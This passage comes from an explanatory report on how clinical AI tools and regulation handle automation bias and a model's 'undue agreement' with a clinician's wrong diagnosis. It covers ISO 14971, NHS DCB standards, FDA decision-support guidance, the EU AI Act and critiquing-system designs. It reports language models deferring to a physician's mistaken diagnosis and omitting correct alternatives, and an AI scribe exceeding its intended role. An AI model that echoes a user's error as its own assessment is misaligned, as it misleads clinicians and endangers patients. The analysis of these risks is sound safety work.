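The second draft defines twelve terms, including "overfitting", "transparency", "explainability" and "bias", but not automation bias or overtrust. It defines "bias" as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. That definition fits a model that works less well for women than for men. It could be stretched to cover a model that gives more weight to input from consultants than from nurses, though the examples in the main clauses concern patients and data.

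The draft's main clauses come closest to automation bias in their advice on staffing. CEN recommends including usability engineers in the risk team because transparency and explainability affect how people use a device, and gives "the potential for bias in interpreting the output" as an example. In the 2025 draft, ISO was more direct and named over-trust among the use-related risks to evaluate, in the clause on the risk that remains after a manufacturer has applied its controls. According to NSF, the published version still includes overtrust as one of the subjects in an annex of 15 example hazards.

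Two other passages in the draft would help with undue agreement if they applied to language models. In the first, CEN recommends that the overall remaining risk include failures that occur "silently", without any message to the user, because they can go undetected. A model that drops embolism from its list after reading the physician's note does give the user a message, but nothing in it shows that something is missing.

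The second passage describes a test for demographic bias. The tester submits a patient's record and notes the diagnosis, then changes the patient's age or gender and submits the record again. If the diagnosis changes without a medical reason, the system may be biased. The two-run test for content steering works in much the same way, so a manufacturer could reuse a procedure it may already have, changing "working diagnosis: pneumonia" instead of "female". The specification covers sepsis scores that use machine learning, so the manufacturer of such a score could use the same test to see how much the physician's orders influence it.

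ISO 14971 still applies in full to a device built on a language model. BSI and AAMI's 2023 guide does not exclude language models from its scope, so on this point it covers more than its successor. Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning* lists IEC 62366-3, a further part of the usability standard, as under development for AI-based devices.

### England's standards for health IT

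ISO 14971 is mainly for manufacturers. England also has a standard for the organisations that install the software. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, general practices and other care organisations that deploy them. Both require the same main elements:

- A *clinical safety officer*, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and decides whether the system is safe enough to use.
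- A *hazard log* records each hazard, what could cause it, what the organisation is doing about it and how much risk remains.
- A *clinical safety case* sets out the argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The organisation presents it in a clinical safety case report.

DCB0129 differs from ISO 14971 in practice mainly in what the manufacturer must show the hospital. Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that a manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 file private as long as it discloses the remaining risks. Under DCB0129, it must give its safety case report to the deploying organisation. A hospital could read the report to see whether anyone had tested the assistant with a wrong diagnosis in the notes.

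The manufacturer can also transfer controls to the hospital, provided it tells the hospital about them. For decision support, a likely example is "clinicians must verify all output". The hospital then has to assess whether its staff can do that. In an emergency department where a physician has four minutes for each review, this control may be documented but not carried out.

Shahidipour explains that these standards cover software medical devices that form part of a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker inside an electronic prescribing system, but not standalone software devices, even if the NHS uses them. The same diagnostic assistant could therefore need a DCB0129 safety case when a company builds it into the patient record, but not when it runs as a separate device in another browser tab, even if the physician makes the same mistake and the model gives the same answer.

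The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England consulted on revising them from 29 June to 11 September as part of its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026). In the supporting information, NHS England acknowledges that AI brings new kinds of risk that the standards "do not adequately address". All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 identified critical gaps, including the governance of AI.

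Only one of the questionnaire's 41 questions was specifically about AI, and it asked whether the *implementation guidance* should extend to AI-enabled technology. It was in the third part, on guidance and support, but NHS England told respondents that changes to the standards would probably come from the second part. Respondents could still raise AI in the second part, where open questions asked about missing requirements and terms that need updating. "Undue agreement" or an equivalent would be a reasonable suggestion for both.

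NHS England promised a report on the responses, but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The revised standards may carry more legal weight than the current ones, which health and care bodies must "have regard to". NHS England expects future versions to use newer powers that can require compliance and can extend to IT suppliers.

### A hazard-log entry for a repeated diagnosis

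Suppose a hospital is about to add a language-model assistant to its patient record, to read the chart, answer questions and list possible diagnoses. The hospital's clinical safety officer could write the following entry, using the woman with the clot as the example case. The entry uses ISO 14971's distinction between a hazard and a hazardous situation to be more precise.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
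| Hazard | The assistant repeats the clinician's wrong diagnosis and presents it as the result of its own analysis |
| Causes | The working diagnosis is in the question or the chart. The model gives it too much weight. The screen does not show which diagnoses came from the clinician |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with an untreated embolism stays on a pneumonia pathway, and staff stop looking for other causes because they believe a second assessment agreed |
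| Harm | Further clots, collapse or death while treatment is delayed |
| Design controls | The assistant lists diagnoses from the findings alone before it receives the clinician's view, and keeps that list on the screen. Later output marks each diagnosis that came from the clinician |
| Protective controls | The software compares the two lists and alerts the clinician if a dangerous diagnosis has disappeared from the second |
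| Information and training | Staff learn that agreement is weak evidence once they have named a diagnosis. Handover notes do not describe such agreement as a second opinion |
| Evidence | Results from paired test cases with and without a wrong diagnosis, a usability test of the alert, and regular audits of missed diagnoses |

The controls follow the order of priority in ISO 14971, which puts safe design first, then protective measures in the device, and information and training last.

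The first design control is hard to build because removing the line "working diagnosis: pneumonia" from the chart isn't enough. A capable model can still infer what the physician thinks from the triage label, an order for sputum cultures or a prescription for antibiotics. The tests therefore need realistic charts, with signs of the physician's suspicions scattered through them as they would be in practice. A tester who adds one sentence to a clean case summary will probably overestimate how well the control works.

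Paired tests matter more because incident reports are unlikely to reveal this hazard. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) make a related argument about systems that stay silent. When a clinician misses a diagnosis after an AI system raised no alert, the incident record shows the clinician's omission but nothing that points to the software. They call the tendency to treat silence as reassurance "AI omission trust". Their paper is conceptual and reports no new data, but the reasoning also applies when a system agrees with a clinician. The woman's record would show that a physician wrongly diagnosed pneumonia. An investigator would have to retrieve the conversation with the assistant and rerun the case without the physician's view to discover that the assistant could have listed embolism.

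The audit in the last row therefore starts from patients rather than complaints about the software. For instance, the hospital could take every embolism that staff diagnosed more than a day after admission, check whether anyone had consulted the assistant before the diagnosis, and rerun those cases.

### How the wording changes the controls

Many logs would contain a shorter entry, "User over-relies on output", which is easy to write but could apply to any product. In ISO 14971's terms, it does not describe a hazard, because it describes the user's response and omits the wrong output that the user responded to.

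If overreliance is attributed to the user, the natural controls are a training module, a banner that reads "AI can make mistakes" and a policy that clinicians remain responsible for every decision. The natural evidence is a list of people who completed the module. ISO 14971 ranks controls of this kind last. Nobody has a reason to ask what input the assistant receives, or to test it twice. Alberdi et al. noticed the same habit in organisations that treat overreliance as a single problem.

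The short entry also misdescribes the woman's case. The physician had chosen pneumonia before opening the assistant, and training the physician cannot restore embolism to the assistant's list.

An invented example shows how the controls act on different parts of the risk. Suppose that clinicians consult the assistant about 2,000 patients a year and have the wrong diagnosis for 200 of them. From the findings alone, the assistant would list the right diagnosis for 75.5% of the 200, or 151 patients. With the clinician's wrong list in front of it, it does so for 65.1%, or about 130. (These are the rates that Lopez and colleagues found for GPT-5 without reasoning on difficult cases.) If clinicians act on a correct suggestion half the time, about ten patients a year lose a correction they would have had:

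P₁ = (21 × 0.5) / 2,000 ≈ 0.5%

If one in five of those patients comes to serious harm, P₂ is 20%, and the assistant's deference seriously harms about two patients a year. A design control that excluded the clinician's list from the first analysis would aim to restore the 21 missing suggestions.

Now suppose the hospital relies instead on training that makes clinicians suspicious of everything the assistant produces, so they act on only a quarter of its correct suggestions. By the same formula, the risk from deference falls by half, to about one patient a year, and the log appears to show an improvement. But the assistant still lists the right diagnosis for 130 patients, and clinicians now act on about 33 of those suggestions instead of 65, so roughly 32 more patients keep a wrong diagnosis.

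Better training might avoid this by teaching clinicians to discount the system's agreement but still take its disagreement seriously. ISO 14971 covers such side effects because it requires manufacturers to consider risks that arise from their risk controls.

The figures also depend on probabilities that few hospitals will know. Measured rates of deference vary widely with the model and the wording of the test. For machine-learning devices, CEN's draft recommends estimating risk from severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. The same approach would be sensible here. A missed embolism can kill, so the entry should rank high in the log even without a reliable rate.

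### Bowtie diagrams

A hazard log lists one hazard per entry, which makes it hard to see that several hazards lead to the same event. Bowtie analysis, a method from safety engineering, shows them in one diagram. The analyst draws an undesirable event (the "top event") in the middle, the sources of risk on the left and the possible consequences on the right, then adds protective barriers on the lines between them. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (2024), written for the NHS, recommends the method because a wide range of people can understand the diagram and see gaps in the controls.

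*Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) uses bowtie analysis to trace the causes and consequences of automation bias in AI-based decision support. The paper proposes preventive measures for developers to take while designing the model, and others to limit the damage after deployment. This approach improves on describing the problem as "user over-relies on output", because it leads the analyst to look for causes in the design.

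The choice of middle event still limits what the diagram can show. If the middle event is automation bias, every line on the left has to end in a clinician favouring the system's suggestion, so a model that defers to the clinician does not fit easily. For the woman's case, a better middle event would be "a wrong working diagnosis goes unchallenged", since all the routes to a shared error lead to it.

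| Route to the unchallenged diagnosis | Possible barrier |
|---|---|
| The physician drops a correct suspicion after seeing a wrong label | The physician records a diagnosis before the label appears |
| The assistant adopts the physician's diagnosis | The assistant analyses the findings before it receives the diagnosis |
| The same hazy patch misleads the physician and the image reader | A finding that the diagnosis doesn't explain, such as the swollen calf, triggers a further test |
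| The evening handover drops the question mark from "pneumonia?" | The handover form has a field for how certain the diagnosis is |

Each barrier needs the same kind of testing as a control in the hazard log, because drawing it on a diagram doesn't show that it works. The right-hand side also needs barriers, for the errors that get through. One might be a review the next morning by a physician who reads the findings before seeing the diagnosis. This would be too late to prevent the mistake, but it could shorten the time the woman spends without treatment for the clot.

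## What do regulators require about overreliance?

Safety standards describe how manufacturers should analyse risk, while the law determines which products regulators examine. In the United States, this depends partly on whether clinicians can check the software's reasoning themselves. The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, but the relevant article doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

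### Four criteria for staying outside US device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress took some decision support out of that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

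1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
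4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, and FDA can require its maker to meet device rules. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in ways FDA did not suggest.

FDA's examples are close to most of the tools in the pneumonia case.

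| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy alert | Exempt | It matches an order to the record, and the clinician can see why it appeared |
| Standard pneumonia order set | Exempt | It offers options based on guidelines |
| Image reader | Device | It analyses an image |
| Sepsis score that sounds an alarm | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Assistant that lists possible diagnoses | Depends on its purpose | It can be exempt if the decision is not urgent and the clinician can review the basis |

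### What the clinician must be able to review

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the medical information it uses. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. FDA expects this information however complex or proprietary the software is, but warns against overloading the clinician with detail.

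In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the intended users have the time and training to assess the evidence. FDA still considers the program a device because its developer does not adequately disclose which information the program takes from the record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

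In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency explains this by citing automation bias, which it defines as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". It lists the two types of error described in human-factors research, errors of commission and errors of omission. It adds that the bias increases in urgent situations, when users cannot adequately consider other information.

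The criterion depends on what the developer intends, and FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". An assistant sold for unhurried outpatient work could therefore qualify, even if emergency physicians at some hospitals use it between patients.

### Did FDA remove the passage on automation bias?

FDA revised its clinical decision support guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and lawyers differ in how they describe the new version's treatment of automation bias. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, published on JD Supra, reports that the agency removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, from the law firm AGG, reports that FDA still highlights automation bias.

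FDA has moved the passage from its discussion of the third criterion, where it was in 2022, to its discussion of the fourth. It now considers automation and urgency when deciding whether the clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendations, rather than whether the software merely supports the clinician's decision.

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria, so moving the passage does not by itself exempt anything. A sepsis alarm is a device under either version of the guidance. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, and called the change a minor correction. Several examples in the guidance still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

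More importantly, the 2026 guidance changes how FDA treats software that gives a single answer. FDA holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third criterion because it goes beyond supporting the clinician's judgement. However, the agency now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

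In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) think FDA now reads the exemption more broadly, and they note that it made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

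Two of FDA's examples of acceptable single answers resemble the case of the woman with the clot. In one, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A physician who already believes she has pneumonia could use it as intended, and it would not mention embolism. In the other, software may return one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software's estimate of how probable embolism is depends on what the physician enters, and this physician left out the swollen calf and the eleven-hour drive. A list of three diagnoses would at least have given the physician alternatives to compare with pneumonia.

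### Whom does the EU AI Act oblige?

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it, such as a hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply it in a way that enables them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

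- understand its capacities and limitations
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the Act labels "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- intervene or stop the system

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They point out a mismatch between the duty and the causes of the bias. The duty falls on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect the bias.

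The Act does not explicitly require deployers to address automation bias. Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 together plausibly oblige deployers to make staff aware of the bias as far as deployers control its causes, though a court could disagree.

It is also uncertain how much a provider has to achieve. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the reading that a provider need only add a notice that clinicians tend to over-rely on AI, because Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*. They would expect measures that make the bias less likely. But such measures can also lead people to discount good advice, which in a hospital would harm patients too.

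Enforcement would be difficult under either reading, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the information staff received or check the time stamps for suspiciously quick approvals. They also warn that investigators may not know what the unbiased decision would have been. This is less of a problem in medicine than in their example of fair hiring, since a later scan can show that the woman had a clot. But time stamps would not help much here, because a physician who spent five minutes reading a well-argued case for pneumonia would appear from the record to have exercised careful oversight.

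### When does Article 14 apply to medical devices?

Article 14 will apply to high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new date in July. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Even then, some products will escape the article:

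- **Low-risk devices.** A device is high-risk under this part of the Act only if it requires assessment by an outside body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves, including certain Class I devices, may fall outside.
- **Existing products.** If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can go on selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change. A significant change ends this exemption. Replacing the language model inside an assistant would probably count as one.
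- **Products that device law already covers well enough.** The amended Act lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where device law offers equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the article takes effect for devices.

In December 2025 the Commission made a separate proposal that could remove the obligation almost entirely, by moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's annex. The high-risk requirements would apply to them only if the Commission adopted a further act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Parliament had wanted a similar move in the July amendments, but the final text made it only for machinery, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The proposal for medical devices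 is still pending. In June 2026 several member states supported it, and Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

The Act's AI literacy duty already applies to hospitals as well as software companies. The July amendments weakened it. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

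### British regulators and the WHO on oversight over time

The World Health Organization's non-binding 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include current chatbots, warns that they can encourage automation bias in both clinicians and patients.

The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), concludes that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because users may scrutinise a system less as they come to trust it. The report describes a year of work with seven AI products, in which the agency and developers tried out existing rules on real cases.

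One of the products, TORTUS, turns spoken consultations into notes. It scored 0.989 for precision in real use, and workshop participants observed that such consistent performance could lead clinicians to check less, which the human-factors literature calls learned carelessness. This point came from discussion, and the report contains no measurements of declining scrutiny. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing output and how heavily they edit it. They also wanted to weigh the severity of errors, not just count them, and to compare the software's error rates with clinicians' own.

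Review time and editing are reasonable but ambiguous warning signs. A clinician may edit less because the notes have improved. If an assistant repeats the clinician's diagnosis, the clinician will see little to edit, so tracking edits would not reveal undue agreement.

Clinician review also partly determines what the MHRA regulates. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, voice tools intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The agency's own sandbox gives reason to be cautious about that boundary, because review may weaken over time and a tool may not keep to its intended role. TORTUS went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails and about 20% with them.

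The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government on new rules, published its recommendations on 10 September. They are not yet binding, and the government has still to respond. HTN reports that the commission wants manufacturers, hospitals and professionals to share responsibility, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after deployment. The commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors in design and testing. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomes this recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*.

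### Independence in one direction

The word "independently" in the FDA's fourth criterion refers to the clinician's review of the software. None of the four criteria addresses whether the software reached its answer independently of the clinician.

The software in FDA's examples often takes a clinician's judgement as input, and in many cases it starts from the diagnosis in the patient's record. In another example, software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, and FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it. If the software also analysed the image, it would be a device. Software that can only build on the radiologist's reading therefore faces less regulation than software that could detect something the radiologist missed. One reason for the stricter treatment is that software that reads images can introduce its own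 errors, but the rule also gives developers a reason to leave out the image analysis that could catch a radiologist's mistakes.

Two of FDA's recommendations are more relevant to this problem. Developers should identify the inputs behind a recommendation, and those inputs should not omit material information. An assistant that followed both might show the physician "working diagnosis supplied by user: pneumonia" and "no information about legs or recent travel". This could prompt the physician to examine the woman's calf. It would not limit how much the physician's diagnosis influenced the assistant's answer, and FDA's recommendations do not include measuring that influence.

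Article 14 also concerns people relying too much on a system's output, and has no counterpart for a system relying too much on a person's input. It requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, not medicine, and that rule concerns the independence of human checkers. Another article, which the July amendments added, mentions biased outputs that "influence inputs for future operations". This describes a system influencing its own later data, the reverse of what happened when the physician typed "pneumonia".

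The risk analysis that device manufacturers must already do could still reveal undue agreement, but only if someone thinks to look for it.

### Is review by the clinician a good enough safeguard?

Regulators have good reasons to rely on the clinician, who can examine the patient, has information the software never receives, and is accountable for the patient's care. They can also check a label, a list of inputs or an override button before a product goes on sale, but they cannot inspect a clinician's state of mind. Exempting software whose reasoning clinicians can review gives developers an incentive to show that reasoning and lets FDA concentrate on products such as sepsis alarms.

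Requiring all output to be independent of the clinician would be unworkable. Software that recommends an antibiotic, for example, needs information about the condition the physician is treating.

A right to review a recommendation does not ensure that clinicians review it. FDA accepts that urgent decisions leave too little time, but time is also short in much routine care, and a full check can take longer than the software saves. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea". Awareness of the risk also has limits. In the Pakistani trial, flawed recommendations lowered scores even among physicians with AI training.

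Even with enough time to review the software's answer, a clinician can miss a mistake that the software has copied from them. If the assistant answers "pneumonia" and discloses accurate inputs and sources, the review has worked as FDA intends, but the flaw is in what the answer leaves out. The clinician is badly placed to notice the mistake because they made it in the first place. Showing more of the software's reasons may even make the error more convincing, as the CORA results on citations suggest.

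A narrower rule could address this while still letting software use a clinician's diagnosis. It would apply only to output that a product presents as its own diagnostic assessment, and would require the developer to report how often a wrong diagnosis from the clinician changes that assessment. Researchers already get such a figure from the two-run comparison they use to measure content steering, and a regulator could ask for it alongside accuracy before the product goes on sale.

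## Can a system be designed to challenge the clinician, and does that help?

Regulators rely mainly on the clinician to check the software, but since the early 1980s some designers have built software that checks the clinician. A *critiquing system* takes the clinician's plan or diagnosis as input and comments on it. Such systems have reduced errors in several studies, but a large trial that followed patients found no clear benefit to their health.

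### Commenting on a plan instead of supplying one

*Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes an early example, a program called ATTENDING that anaesthesia teachers were trying out with residents. Most medical programs of the time took in a patient's details and recommended what to do. ATTENDING also took in the physician's plan, then set out its risks and the trade-offs between them. Another paper on the system, *ATTENDING*, argues that physicians might accept this more readily than a program that in effect gives them orders.

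In the same year, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted a program that recommended cancer treatments so that it critiqued the physician's plan. Their work shows that advising and critiquing systems can share the same medical knowledge. Both work out a treatment, but an advising system displays it, while a critiquing system compares it with the physician's and comments on the differences that matter.

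In the embolism case, a program that gives answers would take the woman's findings and list embolism and pneumonia among the possible diagnoses. A critic would also take the physician's plan, and might return "pneumonia does not account for the swollen calf, and the plan includes no test for a clot". The comment points to the finding the physician should recheck. If the plan is sound, the critic returns little and takes up little of the physician's time.

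A critiquing system built to check prescriptions will comment on the antibiotic but not on the diagnosis. Any critiquing system also needs the clinician's judgment as input. This did little harm in the 1980s, when fixed rules produced the comments, but a language model given the physician's diagnosis may defer to it.

### Fewer errors in the blood bank

Some early experiments took place in laboratory medicine. Before a transfusion, technologists identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donor's cells. They test the blood against a set of sample cells and rule out antibodies one by one, so an early mistake can lead to the wrong conclusion.

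Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, those who used the system had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate (p < 0.000005). If the system made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur in fewer than one in 200,000 such experiments. The p-value does not measure the size of the improvement.

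That experiment compared a critiquing system with no help, but a pilot study from the same project compared one with automation. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, dated by its online edition) describes how 32 certified technologists each used one of two designs. In one, the computer completed parts of the analysis on request. In the other, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer checked for mistakes. The automated design led to 29% more errors than the critiquing one.

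This is likely because people who carry out each step know the case well enough to notice when something doesn't fit. "Brittleness" in the title is the failure of expert systems on cases their rules don't cover, which is when users most need to notice an error. But the study was small, with 32 participants, and antibody identification suits critiquing software unusually well, because the technologist marks off each candidate and the software can catch a slip as it happens. Less of a physician's reasoning is recorded. The woman's record shows only a label, a few orders and a prescription.

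### Who should give an opinion first?

With language models, designers have to decide whether the clinician or the software answers first. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial. Seventy US physicians, 39 of them residents and almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 customised without retraining. The researchers gave it a long instruction to analyse each case independently, set its analysis beside the physician's, and criticise both sets of diagnoses.

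In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the model, read its five diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered alone, using conventional references such as PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Two physicians graded each set of answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

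| Condition | Average score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional references | 75% | 146 |
| Physicians with the AI's opinion second | 82% | 146 |
| Physicians with the AI's opinion first | 85% | 108 |
| The AI alone | 87% | 30 |

Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional references, by 6.8 points when the AI came second and 9.9 when it came first. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so that group's gain over that figure includes any corrections the physicians would have made on a second look without AI.

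An earlier trial used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant benefit. Everett and colleagues therefore credit the collaborative design. They may be right, but more of the physicians in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time (32%, compared with 8% in this one).

Overall, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the group with the other order (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a ten-point difference but could have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions.

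This doesn't establish that software should go first. The model alone scored at least as well as any group of physicians, so relying on it was a good strategy for these six cases. A physician who anchors on the model does worse when the model is wrong, and the researchers planted no errors to see how often that would happen. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model's answer is more persuasive when it comes first, but did not measure this.

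The AI-second group provides some evidence of harm, because its physicians recorded their own answers before consulting the model. After they consulted it, scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. Eleven of those 12 fell by one point out of four, and the other fell by two. The same comparison isn't possible for the AI-first group, because its physicians had no earlier answers.

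When the model went second, it anchored on the clinician's input, as described earlier. Despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. In the AI-first cases the model had seen no physician's list, so the researchers compared its output with lists from the other group. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The sample covered only two of the six patients, so the percentages could differ on other cases.

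This contamination may be one reason the AI-second group did worse on actionable decisions. A model that repeats the physician's three diagnoses and adds two more offers less new material than one that gives five of its own. Physicians may also have been reluctant to revise answers they had committed to. The trial can't separate these two explanations.

After the session, at least 96% of each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own lists. For physicians in the AI-second group, part of that confidence may have come from seeing the AI repeat their own diagnoses.

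Either the physician or the software may anchor on the other's answer if that answer comes first. A physician who sees "pneumonia likely" before making a diagnosis may never think of a clot, and software that receives the physician's diagnosis as input may never mention one.

### Two separate opinions and a comparison

The way out of this dilemma is for neither party to see the other's answer until both have finished. In a hospital, the sequence could run like this:

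1. The software sends the findings to the model without the clinician's diagnosis, and stores the model's list.
2. The clinician writes a list before seeing the model's.
3. The software shows both lists and marks where they differ.
4. For each important difference, the clinician looks for a finding or orders a test that would settle it.

Everett and colleagues intended something close to the first three steps. But the AI-second physicians pasted the case and their answers into a single message, so the model's independence depended on it following an instruction. In 10% of AI-second cases, the model also left out the comparison it was supposed to display. Ordinary software could enforce both the independence and the comparison. Prompts that cast doubt on the clinician's view can restore some of the diagnoses a model drops, but they are unnecessary if the model has never received that view.

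Suppose the physician writes "pneumonia, pleurisy, bronchitis" for the woman with the clot, while the model, given only the findings, lists embolism, pneumonia and lung cancer. Comparing the lists shows that only the model included embolism, and that it did so because of the finding in her calf. The physician can then examine her leg again and order the arterial scan. If the same model or another one comments on the two lists, the original lists should stay on the screen, because a model that has been given the physician's answer may be biased toward it.

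This arrangement can't prevent errors that come from misleading or incomplete shared evidence, such as a misleading X-ray or a case description that doesn't mention the calf. In the trial, everyone worked from the same complete description, but on a ward the physician may have typed the description and left something out.

Changing the format might prompt clinicians to provide fuller findings. Rahdari and colleagues noticed that clinicians engaged more deeply with a model when it played a specialist who needed a formal clinical note than when it played a chatbot taking quick questions. Writing a referral requires the physician to set out the history and examination. The observation covers only engagement, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

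The other drawback is time. Physicians in the AI-second group spent 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Clinics could spend an extra minute and a half on a puzzling patient, but few could do so for every patient with a minor complaint such as a sore throat.

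### A challenger among the agents

Another design uses part of the software to raise objections. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, in which a language model plays a panel of physicians with different roles. One of them, the challenger, looks for signs that the panel has anchored on a diagnosis, points out findings that contradict the leading diagnosis, and proposes tests that could disprove it.

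For the woman with the clot, a system designed to challenge the clinician might prompt them to consider what pneumonia doesn't explain, and suggest the arterial scan. Searching for contrary evidence in this way is meant to counter confirmation bias.

The published results compare the whole panel with models working alone, so they do not isolate the challenger's effect. An improvement could come from the challenger, from the roles that choose tests and watch costs, or from more computation per case. To find out, researchers would have to run the same cases with the challenger removed, and again with an extra panel member that is not told to disagree.

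The results also don't show how a physician would respond to the challenger, because it disputes the panel's diagnosis, not the clinician's. And when one model plays every role, the challenger is likely to miss what the panel misses.

### A safety net in Nairobi

The largest test of a system that challenges clinicians in ordinary practice took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to review the electronic record during each visit.

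Penda's first version waited for the clinician to click a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored advice that was correct. The second version runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends everything written so far to the model, which returns one of three colours:

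- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician has to read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

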